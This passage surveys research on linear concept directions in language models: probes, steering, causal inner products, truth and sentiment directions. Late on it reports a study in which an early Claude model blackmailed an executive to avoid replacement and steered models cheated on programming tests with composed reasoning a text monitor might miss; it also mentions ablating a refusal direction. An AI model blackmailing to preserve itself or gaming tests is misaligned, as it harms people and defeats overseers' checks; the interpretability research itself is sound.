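Zhang and McCoy's alternative is an old scheme called the tensor product representation. Each item has a vector f and each position has a vector r. The network multiplies every coordinate of an item's f by every coordinate of its position's r, and stores the sum of these tables of products over the whole list. Replacing the second number then changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other numbers are, so the scheme predicts both constant displacements and that probes will work. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden state with an approximation built this way, and the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The scheme also accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models, though only on sentences of the form "the actor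 will see the chef", whose structure the researchers knew in advance.

### Displacements and probes under a change of coordinates

Researchers often treat displacements and probes as interchangeable, comparing them by cosine or adding a probe's weights to activations as if they were a displacement. Yao and colleagues show the difference by describing the same activations in new coordinates,

h′ = A h + t

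where A is any invertible matrix and t is a constant shift. The displacement between two activations becomes (A h₁ + t) − (A h₀ + t). The shift cancels, so v becomes A v. A probe, on the other hand, has to give the same reading as before. That requires w′ · (A h) = w · h for every h, and the only solution is w′ = A⁻ᵀ w, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe's constant b absorbs the shift.

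For example, let A double the first of two coordinates, and let the added vector v and the probe w both be (1, 1). Then v becomes (2, 1), but w becomes (0.5, 1), because the probe's weight on the doubled coordinate must be halved to keep its reading the same. The dot product of v and w stays 2, so adding v still raises the probe's reading by the same amount, but the angle between them grows from 0° to 37°. Only rotations and reflections change both vectors in the same way.

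Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that is consistent under every change of coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product, which is a way of measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has definite coordinates, and therefore definite angles, but deny that these angles always reflect what the model computes. In standard attention, multiplying all queries by a matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every attention score unchanged but alters the cosines between keys. This substitution does not affect the residual stream, so angles there are less open to this objection. Yao and colleagues would still want evidence that those angles come out the same when the model is trained again before drawing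 any general conclusion from them, and researchers rarely provide it.

Yao and colleagues also find that single studies can use "direction" to mean both a vector and a line. Arditi and colleagues (2024) estimated one difference-in-means vector for refusal and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the part of activations that lies along it, where only the line matters. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues object that the conclusion drawn from the two together, that there is a single refusal direction, is stronger than either experiment establishes. The objection seems fairly mild, since a vector always determines a line, but it does mean that successful removal doesn't show how much of the vector to add.

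### Strong and weak forms

Each version leaves open how many concepts it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separated a weak form, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all of them this way. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and pointed out that finding more directions does little to confirm the strong form.

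The difference affects research strategy because, if the strong form is true and each direction has a meaning that people can understand on its own, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe a model. Smith doubted both conditions. A direction might track something like the counter in a program's loop, which makes sense only to someone who already understands the program. A network might also encode knowledge without having a direction for it. For instance, a chess player with an internal picture of the board still needs some way to pick a move from it. At some point there must be machinery that just behaves correctly, and many small circuits could together implement the rule for knights without a "knight rule" direction. Smith later wrote that the essay's title should have used "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

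Counterexamples can refute the strong form, that all features are directions, and Lee and colleagues consider the circular representation of the days of the week to be one. They regard the weak form, that some features are directions, as harder to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. Evidence for one feature does not carry over to another, even when both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" may look at pairs like "king" and "queen" while another looks at assumptions about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

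One definition ties every claim about a linear representation to a specific model, location l, feature f and dataset D. The model has formed a linear representation of f if some linear function of the activations at l predicts f with an average error over D below a stated tolerance. The model uses this representation if altering it changes the output as a real change in f would. The error must be averaged over the whole distribution D, not only the examples used for fitting, because a linear function can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

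The result can depend on which feature is tested. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear representation, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Lee and colleagues' precision makes each confirmed claim very local, and they do not explain why some combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset pass the test and others fail.

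### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how displacements and probes are related at the end of a model, where the softmax acts on dot products between the final vector h and the unembedding rows u.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" specifies a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male→female, these include (man, woman) and (king, queen). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Male→female and English→French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language. English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed from English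 to both French and Russian at once.

A concept can have one direction among the word vectors u and another among the text vectors h. The word direction g exists if u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and the differences for all other word pairs that vary in the same concept are positive multiples of a single vector g. The text direction e exists if, for all pairs of texts that differ in how likely they make the concept but not in any separable concept, h₁ − h₀ is a positive multiple of a single vector e. The two sentences about the monarch of England are meant to be such a pair.

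Park and colleagues prove that g is a probe and e is a steering vector. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are a positive multiple of g · h, by the earlier equation for unembedding rows. Adding some of e to h raises these odds, because e · g is positive. It doesn't change the odds for any separable concept, because e is perpendicular to those concepts' word directions. Unlike a trained probe, g is not affected by accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might also learn to detect men, but the g for French would not.

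The word direction and the text direction need not be the same list of numbers, and training gives no reason why they should be. Replacing every u by A u and every h by A⁻ᵀ h leaves every dot product h · u, and so every probability, exactly as it was. Since the angles between word directions do change, Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call an inner product causal if the word directions g and g′ of any two separable concepts are perpendicular under it:

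gᵀ M g′ = 0

Here M is a symmetric matrix that defines the inner product, and the ordinary dot product is the case where M changes nothing. Given a causal inner product, the text direction is

e = M g

up to its length. The vector M g has a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the word direction of every separable concept. If there are enough separable concepts, d − 1 of them pointing in independent directions, only one direction meets these conditions, and e meets them too. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal turns the probe (0.5, 1) back into the displacement (2, 1).

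To find M, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about a separable concept. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, hardly helps one guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how their coordinates vary together. The assumption in fact leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues had no principle for setting them and made the simplest choice.

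"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them from the BATS analogy set. For every concept except thing→part, the word pairs aligned clearly better with the average of the concept's other pairs than random word pairs did. The French→Spanish word direction also worked as a probe for telling French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the male→female word direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's top word was "king". Adding the male→female text direction changed the top word to "Queen" and, at higher strengths, to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

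The steering test shows less than it seems to, because it measures the geometry of the unembedding a second time. Only the unembedding comes after this vector, so the log odds of any two words must change by exactly the strength times the dot product of e with the difference between their unembedding rows. The test doesn't show how a model responds to a direction partway through its layers, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. The method also needs concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, and it is hard to see which pairs would define truthfulness or sycophancy.

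### Perpendicular by default

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) raised a different objection, that unrelated concepts would be nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma 2B, a Google model with a width of 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, so two random directions are typically within a degree or two of a right angle. Using the inverse covariance matrix strengthens the effect, because it amounts to stretching the space until the vocabulary is equally spread out in all directions. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, this stretching would make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories would have the predicted geometry.

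A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the theory from word pairs to hierarchies and tests it on more than 900 concepts. It predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "mammal". Golechha and colleagues ran the paper's code on other material and found the same right angles between joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions. They also found them for categories of random objects and in an untrained unembedding of random numbers.

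Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so right angles between separable concepts are weak evidence that a model has organized its concepts in any particular way. The finding that steering toward "queen" does not affect capitalization is also weak evidence, since most directions in such a large space would leave capitalization unchanged. The alignment of word pairs within a concept is stronger evidence, because unrelated differences would hardly ever align by chance. But that alignment was compared with random words, which, unlike the shuffled pairs used by Fournier and colleagues, cannot show whether it reflects a relation between the paired words or only a difference between two kinds of word.

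### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that linear representations arise from the softmax and the way models learn. In the paper's simplified language, each word has a yes or no for every concept, while a text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". The model learns one vector for each word and one for each kind of text, and predicts the next word with a softmax over their dot products.

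The earlier argument from log odds applies to texts that leave gender open. If the odds of female against male don't depend on the other concepts, u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man are parallel, apart from any components that don't affect the log odds for those texts. But this requires concepts to be close to independent, which is a strong assumption about real language.

Jiang and colleagues' main contribution concerns texts that settle the concept. After a text that settles gender as female, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing. Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of "queen" and "king", h₁ the vector of a text that requires a female word, and h₀ that of a text that requires a male one. The part of the training loss that matters here is

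exp(−Δ · h₁) + exp(Δ · h₀)

Many directions for Δ would bring this arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes Δ in small steps, each of which adds a positive multiple of h₁ and subtracts a positive multiple of h₀. The same two text vectors determine the updates to the difference between "woman" and "man". Jiang and colleagues prove that in the limit all these differences become parallel, wherever they started. If the text vectors are learned at the same time and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the differences also line up with h₁ − h₀. That would explain why the ordinary dot product often works reasonably well even though the softmax does not single it out.

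In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was closer to the word directions for language pairs than to those for other concepts, but the cosines were far lower than in the simulations. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, in which texts and words are entries in a table with no layers in between. The result therefore doesn't depend on the architecture and, like Park and colleagues' theorems, applies only to the last vector.

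### Additive updates and linearity

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the residual stream is additive but not linear. Each layer adds its output to the stream, but if one adds a vector v at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 is not its old value plus v, or plus any simple function of v. Layers 11 to 20 all receive different inputs, and their outputs change nonlinearly through the feed-forward parts, the normalization, and attention to other positions. The additive structure therefore doesn't show that concepts in earlier layers add up too, or that a vector added at one layer has a predictable effect later, although people often infer this from it.

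Adding the same vector v to the stream can have different effects on different texts. Suppose a neuron outputs s − 1 when s is above 1 and zero otherwise, where s is a dot product with the stream, and adding v raises s by 1. The neuron's output stays at zero if s was −1, but rises from 0 to 1 if s was 1. Any smooth network responds almost linearly to very small changes, but the matrix that describes this response can still vary from text to text.

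Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, since each of its layers is a sum of earlier outputs with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. This comparison goes slightly too far, because with residual connections v itself remains in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, whereas without them only its effects are passed on. This may partly explain why a direction found at one layer often works at neighbouring ones. Hewitt accepts that residual connections probably make it easier for a model to learn functions that use information additively. On this view the architecture makes directions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so researchers must judge methods such as steering by their results.

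A related idea is that a concept stored along a direction takes little computation to read. Every neuron and attention head begins with dot products, so it can pick out such a concept in one step, while any other format would need extra computation to decode. Lee and colleagues describe this idea as largely speculative.

They also point out that the proofs concern the last layer, while probes and steering usually work best in the middle of a model. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), for example, studied properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy and found the strongest results at layer 15 of 28. Researchers have also found curved representations most often in the last layer.

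## Finding a concept direction with labelled examples

The most direct way to look for a concept direction is to collect texts with the concept and texts without it, run the model on all of them, and find a direction that separates the two sets of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this for truth in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple true and false statements.

### The procedure

The two sets of texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark put cities and countries into the sentence "The city of … is in …", so their true and false statements have the same form and subject. Otherwise, a probe may pick up something simpler than the concept. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, wanted to separate reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. In the first version of the data, prompt length alone identified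 the question type 96.5% of the time.

The next step is to choose a layer and a token. In a model that reads from left to right, the token must come after the text that determines the label. To find a suitable place, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, or at the very end of the prompt. They concluded that the model gathers information about the whole statement at the end of the statement, and for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 they used layer 15 at the full stop. Many researchers instead fit a probe at every layer and compare the results.

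Running the model on n labelled texts gives n activations of d numbers each. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to 80% of these and tested it on the rest. Testing on held-out statements from the same template shows whether the direction works for new cities. Testing on other subjects or wordings is more informative, so they also made datasets about the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, as well as negated versions of the same statements.

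### Difference in means and the logistic probe

The simplest way to fit a direction needs only two averages:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

To classify a new activation h, one computes v · h and compares it with a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two classes.

A logistic probe turns the readability claim from the previous section into a probability:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

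Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. When d is in the thousands, some w often separates the training examples perfectly. Making that w longer always improves the fit, so researchers usually add a penalty on its length.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the average with the concept exceeds the average without it by (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other tends to be high too. The difference in means is v = (1, 0). If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate linear classifier is

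w = Σ⁻¹ v

up to its length. Here Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), each divided by 0.36, so w points along (1, −0.8).

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but the best classifier still gives it a large weight. The two coordinates rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels much of that variation. This leaves the gap between the class averages at 1 but reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6. With classes of equal size, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

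The vector (1, 0) is a displacement, which describes how the activations differ when the concept is present, and (1, −0.8) is a probe, which describes how best to detect the concept. The covariance of the activations supplies the inner product that converts one into the other. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹v. They multiplied by Σ⁻¹ only when testing on the dataset that v came from, because the unrelated variation may be different in other datasets. In their causal tests, the plain difference in means changed the model's answers more than the other directions did in seven of eight comparisons.

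### The Othello model

Much of the early evidence for concept directions comes from four studies from September and October 2023. One is the Othello study mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players place discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. The study used the model from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, had recovered the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes did poorly at distinguishing black discs from white, but well at distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's.

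Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model, which has eight layers and a width of 512. They labelled each square as empty, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", and tested their probes on 1,000 held-out games:

| Method | Accuracy, lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained model | 34–37% |
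| Guessing the square's most common state at that point in the game | 62% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 91–99.6% |

The labels differ because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A weighted sum of m and t cannot reproduce their product, so a linear probe fails to read the colour even if the activations contain both m and t as directions. A nonlinear probe can read it by multiplying m and t.

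However, the board does not explain everything this model does. In the second half of the game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right, so it probably also has shortcuts that don't require every square.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for quantities instead of categories. They ran LLaMA-2 models on about 187,000 names and headlines and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then fitted latitude, longitude or date by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The table gives R² on held-out examples, the share of the variance that the predictions account for:

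| Predicted quantity | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones, and on some datasets they did worse. Prompting the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before a name noticeably lowered the scores.

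Gurnee and Tegmark raised the serious objection to their own result that the probe might have learned the map from the labels instead of finding it in the model. A model might have a separate direction for each country and no representation of latitude. The probe could still weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, and would then place each city at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 50%. In LLaMA-2 70B, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction relative to others, but in the wrong position. For historical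 figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe memorizes how to convert it to degrees. A set of overlapping regions larger than countries could produce similar results.

### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used film reviews made from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They fitted a sentiment direction to the activations at the adjective in five ways, two of which don't use the labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from the difference in means and the logistic probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The cosine was at least 0.73 between any two of the five directions and at most 0.03 between any of them and a random direction. The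 large disagreement in the two-coordinate example did not occur here, perhaps because the template leaves little unrelated variation for a probe to cancel.

The directions also picked out sentiment in ordinary web text. For tokens that scored highest or lowest along each direction, the predicted sentiment, positive or negative, matched GPT-4's judgement 80% of the time with the difference in means and 89% with the logistic probe. A direction found from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives gave sensible readings on the opening of a Harry Potter book in French.

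Tigges and colleagues also found that models store a summary of the sentiment at commas, full stops and neutral nouns, so researchers can look there as well as at the most emotional word. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, repeated the search in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes classified real film reviews with about 90% accuracy, and probing the last token did not always work best.

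### True and false statements

In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the activations for Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, which shared vocabulary can't easily explain.

A direction for probable text could be mistaken for a direction for truth, because true statements are usually more probable. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, where the relation reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. They also trained probes on unrelated text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tended to be false, so they were detecting something other than truth.

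In one middle layer of LLaMA-2 13B, however, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for the negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also has a direction for close association, as between Paris and France. As an invented example, suppose truth contributes 1 or −1 to the first coordinate and association contributes 1 or −1 to the second. In ordinary statements the two have the same sign, so true ones lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). In negated statements they have opposite signs, so true ones lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The two differences in means are then perpendicular, and a probe trained on ordinary statements cannot separate true from false negated ones. If association is stronger than truth, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both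 sets cancels association and leaves the first coordinate, which is why adding negated statements improved the probes.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) observed this change from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 of 32, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities had an AUROC close to 1 on new ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 up to layer 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only one early layer would have concluded that the model has no general truth direction.

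The same study found limits that choosing a better layer does not remove. Probes for simple facts did not carry over to statements that require counting, such as those about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones.

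In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested probes on ten models, up to Llama 3.1 70B, using statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes after every change of wording, so poor results could not be due to a probe being used on wording it wasn't trained on. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like the models' training data, even for questions the model had answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust.

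Results on Llama 3.3 70B are mostly more encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on this model for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and also worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on lies in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and did equally badly when the user had asked for false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one of them.

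Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training sets fail to find it. But the joint probe doesn't prove that the model has a single notion of truth, because it could add up several separate directions, as the latitude probe adds up countries. Comparing the probes' angles also requires care, because the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations explained 98%.

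*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained on both true and false text would represent truth, and demonstrates it in a one-layer transformer. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so recognizing whether the preceding text is true or false helps a model predict what follows. The transformer first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

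### The depth at which concepts become readable

These studies suggest that the depth depends on how much work the model must do to determine the concept:

| Concept | Model | Where linear probes read it best |
|---|---|---|
| Places and dates | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B | Improves until about half depth, then stays level |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Llama 3, 1B to 8B | Middle layers |
| Emotions such as joy or fear | Llama 3, 1B to 8B | Early layers |
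| Truth of simple facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers, but the middle layers if it must also work for negations |
| Truth of sums and counts | Llama 3.1 8B | Late layers |

A model can recall where Paris is in a few steps, but it has to work out (37 + 15) − 4 before it can tell whether a stated answer is right. Emotions don't fit this pattern well, since distinguishing six of them ought to be harder than telling positive from negative. In 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which have 80 layers, both Ying and colleagues and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) settled on layer 33 for truth. A direction from one layer may also mean something different in another. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Representations in Motion* that when a model is told to lie, its truth direction turns nearly opposite to the honest one in later layers.

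### What a successful probe can miss

The main weakness of all these studies is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. The residual stream starts from the tokens and has thousands of dimensions, so it contains much information about the input that may not affect the output. A probe may also learn the task from its labels, as in the example of the countries.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for the second problem. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the random tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only memorize them. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

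| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden values | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden values | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does almost as well on meaningless labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

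*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorize each word's tag. Researchers can also design the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was an activation's position in the model's written reasoning, since success rates differed between early and late positions. Shuffling the labels within each position left position as the only information that could predict them. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

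Testing with random labels cannot show whether the wording of the inputs alone predicts the correct labels. In Nabi's final dataset, with lengths matched, a single direction separated reasoning problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy, and accuracy with random labels was 49%, as expected. But a classifier that used only the word frequencies of the input text scored 96%. The 99.75% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents reasoning as such.

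Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises this comparison into a rule that a probe's score should be read between a floor, the best score that some simple part of the input allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows. In a small transformer trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe covered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. The model represented the available information as well as before, so the score fell because the new data contained less of it. Garg also compared published results on geography, Othello and truth with a floor computed from the input text. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

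Testing a direction on new subjects and wordings, as in the tests for truth, rules out many such shortcuts, because a shortcut rarely works on all of them. But even a direction that passes these tests may not affect what the model does. Ying and colleagues found directions that accurately distinguished true statements from false ones in every domain they tried, yet steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions improved them.

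## Testing a direction by adding or removing it

A probe compares activations from different texts. Texts that differ in a concept usually differ in other ways too, and any of these differences could explain a change in the model's output. An intervention keeps the text the same and changes only an activation while the model runs, so any change in the output must be caused by the altered activation. Intervention is therefore stronger evidence than probing, although it doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model relies on it in ordinary text.

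### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

A swap replaces that part with its value on another input. If h_A and h_B are the activations at the same place for inputs A and B, the model runs on B with

h′ = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v)v

The toy model of width 4 can illustrate all three. Its final vector for "The capital of France is" was (1, 3, 1, 1). Let v be (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71), which points along the unembedding row for "Paris". Suppose that "The capital of Italy is" produces the final vector (2, 1, 1, 0).

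| Prompt and operation | Vector | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, unchanged | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| France, steering with α = 1.41 | (1, 4, 1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 98% |
| France, ablation | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Italy, unchanged | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Italy, with the component from France | (2, 2.5, 1, 1.5) | 4 | 3 | 73% |

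The France vector has a component of 2.83 along v and the Italy vector has 0.71, so the swap adds 2.12v to the Italy vector. The prompt about Italy then gets the answer "Paris". In a real model, researchers usually intervene in a middle layer, and this arithmetic doesn't capture how the later layers respond.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, while successful ablation shows that the output depended on it. Failed ablation is harder to interpret, because parts of the model that are normally inactive can take over when an experimenter disables another part (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). The operations also differ in how unusual the resulting activation is. A swap sets the component along v to a value that some real input produces. Ablation sets it to zero, which may be rare in practice, and steering can set it to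 any value.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether representations of emotions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and derived one vector for each emotion.

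The researchers first measured when each emotion vector was active. Across a large and varied set of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In another test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number in the prompt changed, so the vectors were not simply responding to emotional vocabulary.

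In the first steering test, the model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. Some were appealing and others repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers added one of these vectors while the model read an option, the model became more likely to choose that option.

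Another test placed the model in a fictional company as an email assistant. The company's emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely blackmails anyone. In the early version, adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

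The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Adding the "calm" vector made the model cheat less often. Subtracting it made the model cheat more often, with outbursts in capital letters in its written reasoning. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes seemed composed and methodical. Someone who monitored only the text could therefore miss the vector's influence.

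These experiments show that the vectors affect behaviour, which reading activations along them could not have shown. Each vector may still represent more than the emotion it is named after. For example, stories about desperate people also tend to involve urgency, danger and broken rules, and a vector derived from those stories may include all of these. Anthropic states that none of the results shows whether the model feels anything.

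Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same approach to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that turns a plain-language description of a trait into a vector by subtracting the mean activation without the trait from the mean activation with it. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, which can help when further training has changed a model's character in unwanted ways. Developers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far activations extend along its vector. A follow-up study derived ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and found that researchers could combine them by adding and subtracting.

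### Strength, controls and variation between prompts

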